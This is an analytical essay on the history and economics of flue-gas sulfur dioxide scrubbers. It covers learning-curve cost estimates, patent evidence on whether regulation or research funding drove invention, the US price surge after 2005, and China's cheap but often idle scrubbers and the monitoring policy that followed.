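Starting in 1976 probably makes the learning rate look higher than it would over the technology's whole history. If the first large scrubbers cost less than those of 1976, as Healey's data suggest, some of the later saving only reversed an earlier increase. However, those data include only 44 scrubbers from 1969 to 1979, and too many factors changed together for the model to explain the rise.

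An early rise in capital costs would make sense, given the corrosion and plugging at the first plants. After building scrubbers that failed, the first buyers learned that a working one cost more than they had thought.

Healey suggests that the industry also moved to large scrubbers too quickly. The largest US scrubber grew from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual maximum size, about 840 megawatts, in roughly five years. Most other energy technologies spent longer at small sizes, where mistakes cost less. Scrubbers had to match the boilers they served, which were already large. This explanation fits the experience of plants such as La Cygne, but the cost data can't confirm it.

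### Higher removal at the same price

The standardized comparison holds removal at 90 percent, but Taylor also plotted the average removal efficiency of each year's new US scrubbers against cumulative capacity. Average efficiency rose from about 70 percent in 1975 to almost 90 percent in 1980, then more slowly. On the fitted curve, efficiency rises about 3.9 percentage points with each doubling of cumulative capacity.

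That curve is smoother than the underlying data. Taylor worried that some dry scrubbers, which typically remove less sulfur dioxide, had been mislabeled as wet ones, and so excluded data points that fell below the best performance of earlier years. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also excluded any real declines in performance.

Sulfur dioxide removal improved fastest between 1976 and 1980, and capital cost fell fastest afterwards. Taylor infers that the industry concentrated first on achieving high removal and only then on cutting cost. A strict standard probably encourages this order, because a cheap scrubber that misses the limit is useless to its buyer.

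The first point on the learning curve, the 1976 estimate of $254 per kilowatt, may also be too low. It is for a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, but the average new scrubber at the time removed considerably less. If the 1976 design would have fallen short in practice, reliable 90 percent removal would have cost more than the estimate, and the later saving was larger than the curve shows.

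The missing credit for removal above 90 percent matters less at the other end of the period. A scrubber that removes 95 percent of sulfur dioxide captures about 5.6 percent more than one that removes 90 percent. If both have the same capital cost, the first costs about 5 percent less per ton captured, which is a small difference compared with a halving of the price.

Falling profits are also unlikely to explain most of the saving. Most vendors already had below-average margins in the late 1970s, so they could hardly have halved their prices without also cutting their costs.

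### Learning from deployment or progress over time

Even with better cost data, researchers would still have to work out why costs fell. Healey cites a 2009 paper by the economist William Nordhaus on the difficulty of separating learning from technical progress that would have happened anyway. For example, better alloys or computer controls might have made scrubbers cheaper even if few companies had bought them.

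A little algebra shows how large the error could be. Suppose that outside progress lowers cost by h percent a year, and that each 1 percent increase in cumulative capacity lowers it by a further r percent. If capacity grows by g percent a year, cost falls by about h + rg percent a year. A researcher who attributes the whole fall to deployment divides it by g and gets:

b = r + h/g

The estimate of b is too high by h/g, where h is the yearly rate at which outside progress lowers cost and g is the yearly growth rate of capacity. If g is 20 percent, h is 2 percent and the true exponent r is 0.07, the estimated b is 0.17. That implies a learning rate of 11 percent, but the true rate is below 5 percent.

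The capital cost of the standard scrubber halved between 1976 and 1995, but it would also have halved if it had fallen by 3.6 percent every year regardless of how much capacity the industry installed. When capacity grows at a steady rate, data cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of capacity, because time and the logarithm of capacity rise together.

The error h/g does not depend on how buyers respond to price, so it remains even if the law determines every order.

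Learning should make costs fall faster when installations speed up, so uneven growth in capacity can help test for it. Scrubber capacity did grow unevenly. After the American peak of 1979 to 1983, Germany went from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual capacity in about seven years, by Healey's estimate. Capital costs fell most steeply in the 1980s too, as one would expect if deployment mattered. However, the design studies from that decade are for 1980, 1982 and 1990, and the eight-year gap makes it impossible to tell whether costs followed installations or fell at a steady pace.

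Some researchers try to separate the effects of research and deployment by adding research to the equation. Healey cites a 2010 study by Lohwasser and Madlener that found a combined learning rate of 12.1 percent for scrubbers, with deployment alone contributing 7.1 percent. Critics argue that this approach treats research and experience as substitutes when each makes the other more useful. In the Shawnee tests, for example, engineers decided what to study based on problems at working plants.

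### Using the curve to forecast costs

Rubin and colleagues intended their curve mainly as a guide for commercially available technologies that few companies have installed. They argue that, for these technologies, forecasts that assume constant costs will probably overestimate the cost of a new environmental rule. For forecasts covering many decades, they advise trying different assumptions, such as a point beyond which costs stop falling or a learning rate that gradually declines. These assumptions account for the risk that learning slows down, but not for the possibility that deployment did not cause all of the original saving.

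Rubin and colleagues had in mind equipment for capturing carbon dioxide from power plants. They report a trial in which researchers used a large climate model, assumed a 12 percent learning rate for carbon capture, and calculated the carbon tax needed to stabilize carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In one scenario, learning lowered the required tax by 24 percent in 2020, 67 percent in 2050 and 1 percent in 2100, compared with constant costs. Because the learning rate can affect results this much, a forecast based on the scrubber curve should test values across the whole range of roughly 1 to 20 percent that five cost estimates allow.

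## Regulation or research funding: what the patent evidence shows

Learning curves combine the effects of everything that made scrubbers cheaper. Patents allow a narrower test, because researchers can use filing dates to check whether inventors became more active when the government tightened its rules or when it spent more on research. Taylor and colleagues made this comparison for sulfur dioxide control and concluded that regulation, or even the prospect of it, did more to induce invention than public research spending did. Their figures are the main support for the claim that regulation rather than research funding drove the improvements in scrubbers.

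### Two sets of patents

Patents on sulfur dioxide control are hard to count because a scrubber combines chemistry, pumps, nozzles and corrosion-resistant materials, which the patent office files under many different categories. Taylor first asked the office's main examiner for scrubbers which categories he searched to check whether an invention was new. Those categories yielded 2,681 patents from 1887 to 1997, which make up the "class set."

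The second group, the "abstract set," came from a keyword search of the abstracts of patents granted between 1975 and 1996, which returned 1,593 patents. Taylor read the abstracts and discarded any that did not aim to remove sulfur dioxide from power plants and other fixed sources. The remaining 1,237 patents fell into 408 categories, so a search limited to a few categories would miss some.

Taylor tested both searches against lists of the 100 patents behind three vendors' successful products. Together, the vendors held almost 40 percent of the US scrubber market between 1973 and 1993. The class search had found 54 percent of the patents, while the abstract search, with a supplementary search of related categories, had found 75 percent. The abstract set is the better record of commercial invention, but it starts too late to cover the first federal standards.

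### The jump around 1970

In the class set, inventors filed no more than four patents a year for decades, but at least 76 every year from 1971 to 1996. The federal government had funded research on air pollution since 1955, so Taylor and colleagues infer that research money produced little commercial invention until regulation created a national market. Patenting also stayed high after 1975, when federal research spending fell. But the early research budgets were small, so the years before 1967 don't show what a large program would have achieved without a market.

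The timing of the jump is less clear than this account suggests. Taylor and colleagues say that the quiet period lasted until 1970, but according to the dissertation it ended in 1966. Patenting then rose more than tenfold between 1967 and 1971, including a 59 percent rise in 1971 alone. There were at least 76 patents in 1971, so there must have been at least 48 in 1970. This implies that about 60 percent of the increase had happened by the end of 1970. Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments that December, and EPA issued the first standard for new plants a year later.

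Most of the increase therefore came before the law credited with causing it. Inventors may have seen the law coming, since Congress had considered national standards in 1967. But the government also sharply increased its spending on sulfur dioxide research in fiscal year 1968, which began in July 1967. Patents and research money started to climb at almost the same time, when a national market also seemed possible, so we can't tell from the start of the jump which mattered more. The quarter century of steady patenting that followed is better evidence for regulation, because the market outlasted the research budget.

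### The 1988 peak and the bill that failed

Both sets of patents peak in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Taylor takes this agreement as a sign that the peaks are real, though the two sets probably share many patents. The 1977 and 1990 Amendments and the 1979 standard are an obvious explanation for three of the peaks.

No new law explains the patent activity in 1988, but in 1987 the Senate had made a serious attempt to tighten the Clean Air Act's controls on the pollutants that cause acid rain. The bill failed, but many in the industry expected a later one to pass. Inventors had good reason to act before it did, because a vendor that waited for the final vote might lose the patent to a competitor.

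Taylor showed the chart of patents to twelve experts, and eleven agreed to interpret it. Nine mentioned the growing concern about acid rain in discussing the 1988 peak. Eight of those nine said the industry had expected legislation and had increased its testing of equipment that could remove a moderate share of the sulfur dioxide. Another expert credited research by EPRI and Radian. The experts gave these explanations about eleven years after the peak, so hindsight may have shaped their answers, but many had worked in the industry at the time.

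Taylor also tested the link with a regression, which estimates how much the number of patents changed in the years around each event. It used the abstract set and covered 20 years, from 1974 to 1993:

Patents filed = 51.7 + 22.5A − 0.5B + 16.3C + 5.3D

Each letter equals 1 in the years when Taylor expected inventors to respond to an event, and 0 in every other year.

- A is the 1977 Amendments, in 1978 and 1979.
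- B is the 1979 standard, in 1979 and 1980.
- C is the failed bill, in 1988.
- D is the 1990 Amendments, in 1991 and 1992.

The equation predicts about 52 patents in a year with no event and 68 in 1988. Together, the four events explain 64 percent of the year-to-year variance in the number of patents.

Almost all of that comes from 1978, 1979 and 1988. The 1990 Amendments added only about five patents a year, and the 1979 standard added none. The effects of the 1977 Amendments and the 1979 standard are hard to separate because their periods overlap in 1979. Still, the equation gives about 51 patents for 1980, the first full year after EPA issued the standard, and that is no more than usual.

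The variable for the failed bill also makes the result look stronger than it is. It covers only 1988, so the equation fits that year perfectly whatever caused the peak. Without it, the events explain 49 percent of the variance. A variable for any other unusual year would also have improved the fit. The regression has no variables for earlier acid rain bills that congressional committees approved. Taylor and colleagues call the 1987 attempt the most serious, a reasonable ground for singling it out, but a test of whether anticipation drives invention should have included the attempts that no peak followed.

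With only 20 observations, four meaningless variables would explain about 21 percent of the variance by chance, on average. The standard correction for this lowers the 64 percent to about 54 percent.

### Why coal-cleaning patents collapsed after 1979

Coal cleaning, which removes sulfur before the coal burns, accounted for roughly two-thirds of the 1978–79 peak, the biggest in the data. Taylor also ran the regression separately for each type of technology and found that, in those two years, inventors filed about 15 more coal-cleaning patents a year than usual, but only about five more scrubber patents.

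Coal-cleaning patents rose every year from 1974 to 1978. The 1971 standard let companies comply by burning cleaner coal, and after the 1973 oil embargo the government promoted coal as a replacement for imported oil. After the 1979 standard required more sulfur removal than coal cleaning could achieve, patenting dropped sharply and stayed below its earlier level through 1993.

Taylor and colleagues mention in a note that public spending on coal-cleaning research continued after 1979. Patenting still fell as the new-plant market shrank, which makes coal cleaning the best test in the patent record of whether inventors respond more to the market or to research funding.

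Coal cleaning may also have been reaching its technical limits. One expert recalled getting poor results when evaluating cleaning methods between 1978 and 1981, and another said the approach never worked out. But removing a quarter of the sulfur is a poor result mainly when the law requires much more. Under the 1971 standard, cleaning had been useful to plants whose coal contained only slightly too much sulfur.

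The 1979 standard changed what people invented more than how much they invented. Total patenting was no higher than usual in 1980, but inventors had turned away from coal cleaning. Experts and conference papers indicate that the standard also encouraged work on dry scrubbers. A strict rule can therefore end research on a cheap method that solves part of the problem. This was a loss because the old plants were exempt from the standard and could still have used cleaner coal.

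The regressions provide only weak evidence that regulation affected patenting of scrubbers alone. Regulatory events explained at most 28 percent of the variance in scrubber patents, and the result was not statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues later reported 63 percent, but for a broader group of patents that also covered new reagents, uses for by-products, measuring equipment and methods of capturing sulfur inside the boiler.

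### Comparing regulation with research spending

To measure research funding, Taylor and colleagues compiled a forty-year series of public spending on sulfur dioxide control from the records of the Bureau of Mines, EPA, the Department of Energy, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. They then tested how well this spending explained the number of patents.

| Patents | Explanation tested | Share of variance explained |
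|---|---|---|
| Abstract set | Regulatory events, including the failed bill | 64% |
| Abstract set | Regulatory events, without the failed bill | 49% |
| Abstract set, coal cleaning only | Regulatory events, including the failed bill | 73% |
| Abstract set, scrubbers only | Regulatory events | 28% at most |
| Class set | Regulatory events, including the failed bill | 39% |
| Class set | Public research spending | 4% |

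Spending also had a negligible correlation with the abstract set. The 4 percent is most fairly compared with the 39 percent, since both figures describe the class set, but several differences between the two tests still favor regulation.

One difference between the tests is that the test of regulation could use a separate variable for each of the nine regulatory events Taylor and colleagues list between 1955 and 1990, while the test of research had only one variable. With forty years of data, nine meaningless variables would explain about 23 percent of the variance on average, and one would explain less than 3 percent.

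Taylor also chose periods for regulatory events that gave inventors a year to anticipate each event and a year to react to it. The description of the research test includes no such adjustment. The test appears to compare patents with spending in the same year, although public research can take years to produce something a company can patent. Federal spending peaked in fiscal year 1975 and patents peaked in 1978 and 1979, with the main reports from EPA's Shawnee test program published in between. A delay of three or four years would line up the two peaks. A single match like this could easily be a coincidence, but a test without a delay would miss the connection even if it were real.

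The spending figures also have large gaps. They leave out private research, because Taylor and colleagues could not obtain figures for the whole period. They omit the Tennessee Valley Authority, an important funder, because it paid for its research from its own revenue, and public research on coal cleaning, because the records were inconsistent. The patents do include coal cleaning, which accounts for most of the 1978–79 peak.

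Even if we accept the 4 percent figure, research spending may have had an effect. Explaining 4 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, and with forty yearly observations, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.48. Spending would then explain about 23 percent of the variance.

The method probably biases the results against regulation. If the test on the class set used the same short periods as the one on the abstract set, it assumed that an event stops affecting patenting after about two years. But patenting jumped around 1970 and stayed high for a generation. A variable that switched on in 1971 and stayed on would have fitted the class set much better, so 39 percent may understate how much the rules mattered.

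Taylor's dissertation did test one form of research support the same way it tested the laws. Its regression on the abstract set treated the Department of Energy's clean-coal demonstration program as an event with a two-year period, and adding that event did not improve the fit at all. This is fairer evidence that research support did less than regulation to prompt patents, although the two years were 1986 and 1987, when the program had barely started.

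*Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, a companion article by the same authors, concludes more cautiously that technology-push measures "appear to be less effective at prompting invention than demand-pull instruments." The data support that wording better than the claim that research funding hardly mattered.

### Inventions that nobody patented

Companies usually file patents because they expect to sell something, so patents measure commercial invention well but public research poorly. Four of Taylor's experts said patents mattered less in this field because EPA, the Department of Energy and EPRI did so much of the work and shared much of it freely. Before 1986, federal agencies were under little pressure to patent. EPA directly owned only four of the 1,237 patents in the abstract set, and it preferred to let private partners own the patents on its inventions. Some publicly funded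 work is therefore missing from the patent count, and some is counted as the work of private firms.

Patent records miss some of the most valuable inventions. Taylor considers forced oxidation arguably the most important advance in the field. Four experts believed that nobody had patented it, although a fifth thought that broad earlier patents covered it. According to one expert, the right way to wash a mist eliminator was another important technique that was unpatented. Engineers at Shawnee had worked on both techniques.

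Shawnee thus helped make scrubbers reliable without adding much to the number of patents. A regression that measures invention by patents would show almost no effect from the program, however useful its results were. Operators also made many small improvements that they never patented, so patent counts understate the benefits of deployment too.

### Three claims about regulation

People use the patent record to support three claims that need different evidence: that regulation created the market for scrubbers, that regulation caused people to invent better ones, and that research funding mattered little. The American Prospect, a political magazine, treated the first two claims as one when it presented the chart of patents as a remarkable case of the government making pollution unprofitable and letting companies find the answer. It also took the chart as support for cap-and-trade, although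 Taylor and colleagues argue that this history gives no reason to prefer trading to fixed standards.

That regulation created the market is close to certain from the history of scrubber orders alone, without any evidence from patents.

The evidence that regulation caused invention is good but incomplete. Patenting stayed high for as long as the market existed, and coal-cleaning patents collapsed when the 1979 standard made the technology inadequate for new plants. The regressions add less evidence than their headline figures suggest. Popp's plant study links patents from the years of fixed standards to lower operating costs, which adds some support.

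The patent evidence does not rule out an important role for research funding. The regressions measure only whether patents rose and fell with public spending, so they may not reflect Shawnee's main achievement, which was showing companies how to run existing equipment. Shawnee may also have protected the market for scrubbers by helping the 1971 standard survive the utilities' lawsuits. If so, some of the invention that Taylor and colleagues attribute to regulation also depended on research funding, and a regression that estimates a separate effect for each cannot measure that dependence.

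### Evidence from Japan and Germany

It is hard to rule out a worldwide cause, such as progress in chemistry or computer controls, using American data alone. Popp (2006), in *International innovation and diffusion of air pollution control technologies*, compared patenting of equipment to control sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the United States, Japan and Germany. Inventors responded mainly to regulation in their own country, and much less to rules abroad.

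This strengthens the case that regulation prompts invention, because the three countries tightened their rules at different times, and general scientific progress would have raised patenting in all of them at once. However, it doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of research funding. Governments often pay for more research when they tighten rules, as the United States did in the 1970s, so each country's research budget could have risen at the same time as its rules tightened.

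Foreign rules mattered surprisingly little, given that vendors could sell abroad, as American ones did in Germany. One explanation is that much of the inventive work was fitting equipment to local conditions. Taylor's abstract set is consistent with this. Americans accounted for 91 percent of the coal-cleaning patents, and much of the sulfur in American coal is in a mineral form that washing can remove. Germans accounted for only 3 percent of those patents, and German coal is hard to clean. They had 26 percent of the patents on scrubber by-products, in a country with little natural gypsum and little room for landfills.

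Popp's other study of that year, *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion* (Popp 2006), suggests that this local work is essential. It examined how American coal plants adopted equipment for controlling nitrogen oxides, and found that American companies had to do their own research to adapt foreign inventions before plants in the United States would use them. Environmental rules still had a much larger effect on adoption than anything else Popp measured, and plants did not adopt a technology just because it existed. He also found that plants put off buying when they expected better equipment to come along, and a legal deadline limits how long they can wait.

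### Standards together with research

Taylor and colleagues reject a policy of funding research and requiring nothing until the technology matures, which was roughly US policy from 1955 to 1970. They thought that under such a policy improvements would come slowly or depend on inventors in other countries. They do not, however, recommend regulation instead of research.

They also consider whether a government could get inventions cheaply by threatening to regulate without ever doing so. The 1988 peak suggests that a threat can work for a while. But eventually companies would stop believing it, and inventors who had trusted it could lose their investment, much as developers of dry scrubbers did after the 1990 Amendments.

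They propose what they call an "informed traditional" policy, which combines public research funding with a strict, regularly reviewed standard, an approach they prefer to emissions trading. They expect the combination to bring a technology to its lowest cost sooner.

They also want the rule to give as many companies as possible a reason to improve the technology. That is a reason to cover existing plants, which the 1971 and 1979 standards exempted. But they concede that covering every plant at once would be too disruptive to be politically feasible, and that the government would have to phase the rule in.

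## 2004 to 2026: how well the scrubber curve predicted later costs

The last cost estimate behind the 11 percent learning rate is for a 1995 scrubber. The two biggest waves of scrubber building came later, in China from about 2005 and on a smaller scale in the United States soon afterwards, so they are a fair test of the curve. Prices rose steeply in the United States during the boom and fell steeply in China, but many of the Chinese scrubbers were switched off much of the time.

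The curve predicted a modest fall in scrubber costs. *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (Xu, Williams and Socolow, 2009) put world capacity at 227 gigawatts in 1998. China alone had 266 gigawatts by the end of 2007, nearly all of it new, so the world total had somewhat more than doubled. The standard 500-megawatt scrubber had cost $254 per kilowatt in 1976 and $127 in 1995 (in 1997 dollars). With an 11 percent reduction per doubling, one more doubling would have lowered the cost to about $113.

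### The American price surge

Federal averages from these years show little about the cost of new scrubbers because they cover every scrubber in service, however old. In *Environmental Compliance Equipment Costs*, a table of government data, the average American scrubber cost $118 per kilowatt in 1990 and $124 in 2003. An industry source quoted in *Backfitting Powerplants to Control Emissions Is Picking Up Steam*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, said that new scrubbers installed in the mid-1990s had cost more than $200 per kilowatt and that the usual range had fallen to $150 to $200 by the time of the article.

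In 2005 EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which called for large cuts in sulfur dioxide across 28 eastern states, and power companies rushed to order scrubbers. Twelve of them pooled their cost data through an industry association, the EUCG. Power Magazine published the 2007 averages in *What's that scrubber going to cost?* and an update covering 2008 under almost the same title.

| Survey | Average project cost per kilowatt | Change from previous survey |
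|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about $264 | – |
| 2007 | $319 | +21% |
| 2008 | about $408 | +28% |

The 2005 and 2008 costs are calculated from the percentage changes. All three figures are in nominal dollars and cover far more than the standard scrubber on the learning curve. The 2007 figure includes new chimneys, site preparation, wastewater treatment and changes to the boiler. The scrubber alone cost $243 per kilowatt.

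Construction prices had also risen sharply. The cost of large refinery projects rose 66 percent between 2000 and 2007, according to an index cited in an exhibit from New Mexico's environment department (NMED, 2018). Refineries and power companies hired many of the same contractors and bought the same materials, so the index is a rough guide to how scrubber construction costs changed.

That index and the adjustments from EPA's cost manual put the 2007 survey on roughly the same basis as the learning curve.

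| Step | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Average project in the 2007 survey | $319 |
| The scrubber alone | $243 |
| At construction prices of 2000 | $146 |
| In a new plant, without the 30 percent retrofit premium | $113 |
| At 500 megawatts instead of the survey's average of 1,019 | $138 |

The fourth row matches the curve's prediction exactly, but the match depends on choices that favor the curve. Retrofit premiums vary from site to site, and the original estimates may have included some ductwork that the second row leaves out. The survey found hardly any savings from increasing size beyond 300 megawatts, which would make the last adjustment unnecessary.

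The choice of price index matters most. Consumer prices rose only about 20 percent between 2000 and 2007, and using that figure instead of 66 percent would raise the last row to about $190, well above the 1995 estimate. The refinery index also includes any increase in contractors' profits, so using it treats higher profits from strong demand as if they were higher material costs.

American scrubbers may therefore have stayed close to the curve in a narrow technical sense, but even the favorable calculation shows little sign that they became cheaper after 1995. A company that used the curve to budget for a scrubber in 2007 would have badly misjudged the cost.

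### Shortages of vendors, metals and welders

Power companies expected to start up 180 scrubbers between 2007 and 2010, according to Power Magazine's *Plant Economics*. They had retrofitted only 14 in the 1990s. The number of vendors had not kept up. A company that would once have received five or six bids might now get one or two, and at least one request attracted none.

Equipment also took longer to arrive. A ball mill, the machine that grinds the limestone, took 32 weeks from order to delivery in the fall of 2003 and 75 weeks by April 2007. Buyers were competing with Chinese power companies for some equipment. Welders were scarce too, especially on the Gulf Coast, where builders were still repairing damage from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita.

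Rising metal prices added to the cost of scrubbers, whose corrosion-resistant alloys contain nickel and molybdenum. The price of nickel tripled between November 2005 and January 2007, and the price of molybdenum rose eightfold in five years. In the 2007 survey, companies attributed most of their cost increases to alloy steels and to the systems that handle limestone and waste. They attributed the least to construction labor and concrete, even though the cost of these had risen by 28 percent.

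One company in the survey was building several similar scrubbers in sequence, which is where learning by doing should be easiest to see. Its suppliers raised their prices by an average of 30 percent over the program. The company may well have become better at building scrubbers, but any saving was too small to offset the increase.

Buyers also had good reason to accept high scrubber prices. Allowance prices reached $1,600 a ton in late 2005. At that price, a scrubber at the 500-megawatt plant in EPA's manual would have saved 57,000 allowances a year, worth about $91 million. It would have cost about $160 million at the survey's average and about $15 million a year to run, so it could have paid for itself in a little over two years. By 2007 allowances had fallen to between $500 and $550, which would have lengthened the payback to about eleven years, but companies that had to meet a legal deadline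 still needed their scrubbers.

The learning curve relates cost to installed capacity and has no variable for how many companies are trying to add more at once. When a rule leads much of an industry to order the same equipment within four years, vendors fill their order books and raise prices long before anyone can learn from the new units. Spreading out the deadlines would probably have lowered the cost, but it would also have delayed cleaner air.

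The surge eventually showed up in the federal averages. *Electric Power Annual 2010* (2011), from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, shows the average cost of all existing scrubbers rising from $135 per kilowatt in 2007 to $187 in 2009 and $290 in 2010. New construction alone probably doesn't explain the last jump. Even if the capacity in the average had grown by half that year, the new scrubbers would have had to cost almost $500 per kilowatt. A change in which plants reported, or in what they counted, probably contributed.

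Running costs followed a similar path. Unadjusted for inflation, they fell from $1.35 per megawatt-hour in 1990 to $0.96 in 2000, which fits the operating-cost curve Taylor measured over much the same period. By 2010 they had risen to $1.62. Inflation accounts for part of the increase, but the published averages don't show whether the rest came from more expensive materials, scrubbers being run harder, or something else.

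### The same design in 2013 and 2024

The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy maintains the formulas that EPA uses to estimate scrubber costs across the power industry. Comparing the 2013 and 2024 editions of its *Wet FGD Cost Development Methodology* suggests that the technology had stopped changing much. Both editions assume a scrubber that removes 98 percent of the sulfur dioxide, needs twelve extra workers at a 500-megawatt plant and costs 1.5 percent of its base price to maintain each year. In both, the lowest emission rate that vendors will guarantee is 0.04 pounds per million Btu. The firm may simply have carried some of these assumptions forward, but it had a database of recent projects and could have revised them.

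For a 500-megawatt retrofit, the 2024 formulas give $832 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars. Sargent & Lundy found that capital costs had risen 48 percent since the 2016 edition, mostly because construction prices jumped 29 percent in 2021. The plant cost index in Chemical Engineering (2024) rose 47 percent, from 541.7 in 2016 to 797.9 in 2023. After adjusting for construction prices, then, a scrubber cost about the same at the end of this period as at the beginning.

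That comparison is partly circular, because the firm used the same index to update its older costs. But it also checked its formulas against recent projects, and a large improvement in the technology would probably have shown up there.

The $832 isn't directly comparable with the older figures because it includes about $76 for financing during construction and $47 for a treatment plant that newer wastewater limits require. Rules can make a technology more expensive by requiring it to do more, and on a learning curve for the complete project, that added cost would look like a failure to learn.

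Rubin and colleagues expected roughly this kind of long plateau once scrubbers had been on the market for 30 or 40 years. Savings also slow as capacity grows, because each equal percentage drop in cost requires total capacity to double. By the end of 2010 the world had more than 700 gigawatts of scrubbers, including more than 500 in China. Even at a constant 11 percent per doubling, the next 11 percent saving would have required another 700 gigawatts, which is most of the combined coal-fired capacity of China and the United States in 2007.

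### Nitrogen oxide catalysts

A similar test is possible for the 12 percent learning rate that Rubin and colleagues found for selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides. At that rate, two to four doublings would lower the 1983 estimate of $105 per kilowatt (in 1997 dollars) to between $81 and $63, close to the $60 to $80 that EPA expected American plants to pay.

Plant owners paid about twice as much, according to the ENR article. The catalyst has to sit at a particular point in the exhaust path, and fitting it into old plants was harder than engineers had expected. Many companies were also building at once, which again caused a shortage of workers. MasterResource, a blog that favors free energy markets, quotes industry survey data for 22 units of about 700 megawatts. The units cost an average of $125 per kilowatt in 2004 dollars, and the most expensive cost $221. Adjusted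 for general inflation, the average is about what engineers had estimated for a standard plant in 1983.

The price of the catalyst itself fell by half over about ten years, and the catalyst also lasted longer. Rubin and colleagues note that its main metals, vanadium and titanium, showed no consistent change in price over that time, so cheaper raw materials cannot explain the saving. They credit better manufacturing and competition between suppliers. This is some of the clearest evidence of progress in either technology, because it concerns a single factory-made part whose ingredients have known prices. But the catalyst is only part of the total cost, and the cost of fitting the equipment into an old plant depends on the site.

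### China's cheap scrubbers

China built scrubbers faster than any country had before. The government had planned to cut national sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 percent between 2000 and 2005, but they rose by 28 percent. The government set the same goal for 2010 and this time required scrubbers on a huge scale. The share of coal-fired capacity with scrubbers rose from 10 percent at the end of 2005 to 48 percent two years later. In each of those two years, Chinese companies installed about as much capacity as the United States had accumulated in three decades.

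Scrubbers were also very cheap to build in China. Xu's *Environmental Policy and Air Pollution in China* (2021) uses an industry survey of 113 projects totaling about 84 gigawatts. The cost per kilowatt fell sharply as the market grew, and contracts averaged about $35 per kilowatt. In 2007, American companies were paying roughly seven times as much for the scrubber alone.

The cost reduction predicted by the learning curve for China depends on whether experience is measured by Chinese or world capacity. Chinese capacity grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2000 to 266 in 2007, just over five doublings. At 11 percent per doubling, that would lower the cost by about 46 percent. World capacity only a little more than doubled, which would lower it by about 12 percent. Neither figure clearly applies to Chinese vendors, who were new to the business but could buy foreign designs.

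Licensing those designs cost very little. More than 90 percent of the Chinese scrubbers in place by the end of 2010 came from domestic firms that had licensed foreign technology. One of these firms paid an American company $652,118 up front, plus royalties of about 2 percent of each contract, for training, documents and trade secrets based on thirty years of other people's experience. At a contract price of $35 per kilowatt, the royalty was about 70 cents per kilowatt.

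China also had advantages that had little to do with scrubbers. Its universities produced 213,000 engineering graduates from four-year programs in 2000 and 813,000 in 2010, and wages were low. Wet scrubbers already dominated the world market, so Chinese manufacturers could standardize on one type and produce it in volume. Many new firms entered the business and competed on price, while American buyers struggled to get a second bid.

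The Chinese survey took place between February and August 2006 and covered projects that were already running or under construction at the end of 2005, so many of the contracts predate the worst of the rise in nickel prices. The comparison with China therefore doesn't show that American prices rose because too few vendors were competing, even though both countries bought metals on world markets.

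Many Chinese scrubbers were also of lower quality. When mainland firms built scrubbers for two power plants in Hong Kong, they charged three to four times the mainland price. Xu attributes most of the difference to higher quality, meaning better equipment and construction and enough spare parts to keep the scrubbers running when something broke. Higher wages explain some of the rest. The Hong Kong scrubbers still cost only about half as much as comparable American ones.

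A mainland price of $35 per kilowatt therefore implies roughly $105 to $140 in Hong Kong and $210 to $280 in the United States. The $243 in the 2007 survey falls within the American range. On these figures, the difference between mainland and Hong Kong prices is about 40 percent of the gap between mainland and American prices, so lower quality explains a large part of that gap, but less than half.

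Buyers accepted low quality because many of them did not intend to use the equipment much. China had split its power industry into several competing state-owned corporations in 2002, and they were all short of money for new plants. Head offices made the investment decisions, so the managers who would have to deal with a bad scrubber had little say in choosing it.

### Getting the scrubbers to run

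In April 2007 China's environmental regulator announced that fewer than 40 percent of the country's scrubbers were running reliably and continuously. In 2006, plants with scrubbers in the coastal province of Jiangsu removed only about 31 percent of their sulfur dioxide, although a working wet scrubber removes more than 90 percent.

The capital cost looks less impressive relative to the pollution captured, which installation prices alone don't show. A scrubber that costs $35 per kilowatt and removes 31 percent of the sulfur dioxide is no better value than one that costs $88 and removes 79 percent, the highest rate China reached by 2010.

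The Chinese government already charged plants for their emissions, but the charge was too low to change their behavior. Even after increases planned for 2010, a plant burning typical coal would have paid about $1.30 per megawatt-hour if it never ran its scrubber. Running a scrubber in the United States cost an average of $1.20 per megawatt-hour. Xu and colleagues had no equivalent figure for China, but if the cost was similar, a plant manager would have had almost nothing to gain from running the scrubber.

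A new policy that took effect on July 1, 2007 required plants with scrubbers to install instruments in the chimney that measured emissions continuously and sent the readings to the government. How much a plant earned for its electricity now depended on how much of the time its scrubber ran. A plant that ran its scrubber 100 percent of the time received an extra $2.00 per megawatt-hour, one at 80 percent received nothing extra, and one at zero paid a penalty of $9.90. The difference between always and never running the scrubber was $11.90 per megawatt-hour, about ten times the American running cost.

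In Jiangsu, scrubbers ran 62 percent of the time in May 2007 and 97 percent in July, according to the province's own figures. The new monitors confirmed the July figure, but the May figure predates the policy and is harder to check. Two months is too short for much learning, so most of the increase probably came from operators turning on equipment they already had.

A set of monitoring instruments cost about 500,000 yuan around 2010, or roughly $75,000, which is less than half a percent of the price of a 500-megawatt scrubber, even at the low Chinese rate. By comparison, Xu estimates that a single visit by a government inspector cost about $2,000, and a visit reveals only what the plant is doing that day.

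Xu defends the decision to install first and worry about operation later. The amount of sulfur dioxide captured is roughly proportional to A × B, where A is the capacity of the scrubbers and B is the share of the gas they remove. Suppose that a given amount of government effort can either add α megawatts of scrubbers or raise the removal rate by β percentage points. Building more is then the better choice as long as:

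α/A > β/B

In Xu's example, the government starts with 7,000 megawatts of scrubbers that remove 31.3 percent of the sulfur dioxide. The same effort can add either 4,500 megawatts of capacity or one percentage point to the removal rate. Adding the capacity would increase the sulfur dioxide captured by 64 percent, and raising the removal rate would increase it by about 3 percent. Adding capacity remains the better choice until the total reaches about 141,000 megawatts. China passed that level in 2006 or 2007, about when it began to enforce scrubber operation.

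The match is less impressive than it seems, because Xu chose the figure of 4,500 megawatts to fit what China did. The model also leaves out the cost of rebuilding or repairing equipment that was never meant to work. Its basic logic is still sound, since inspections achieve very little when almost nobody has a scrubber.

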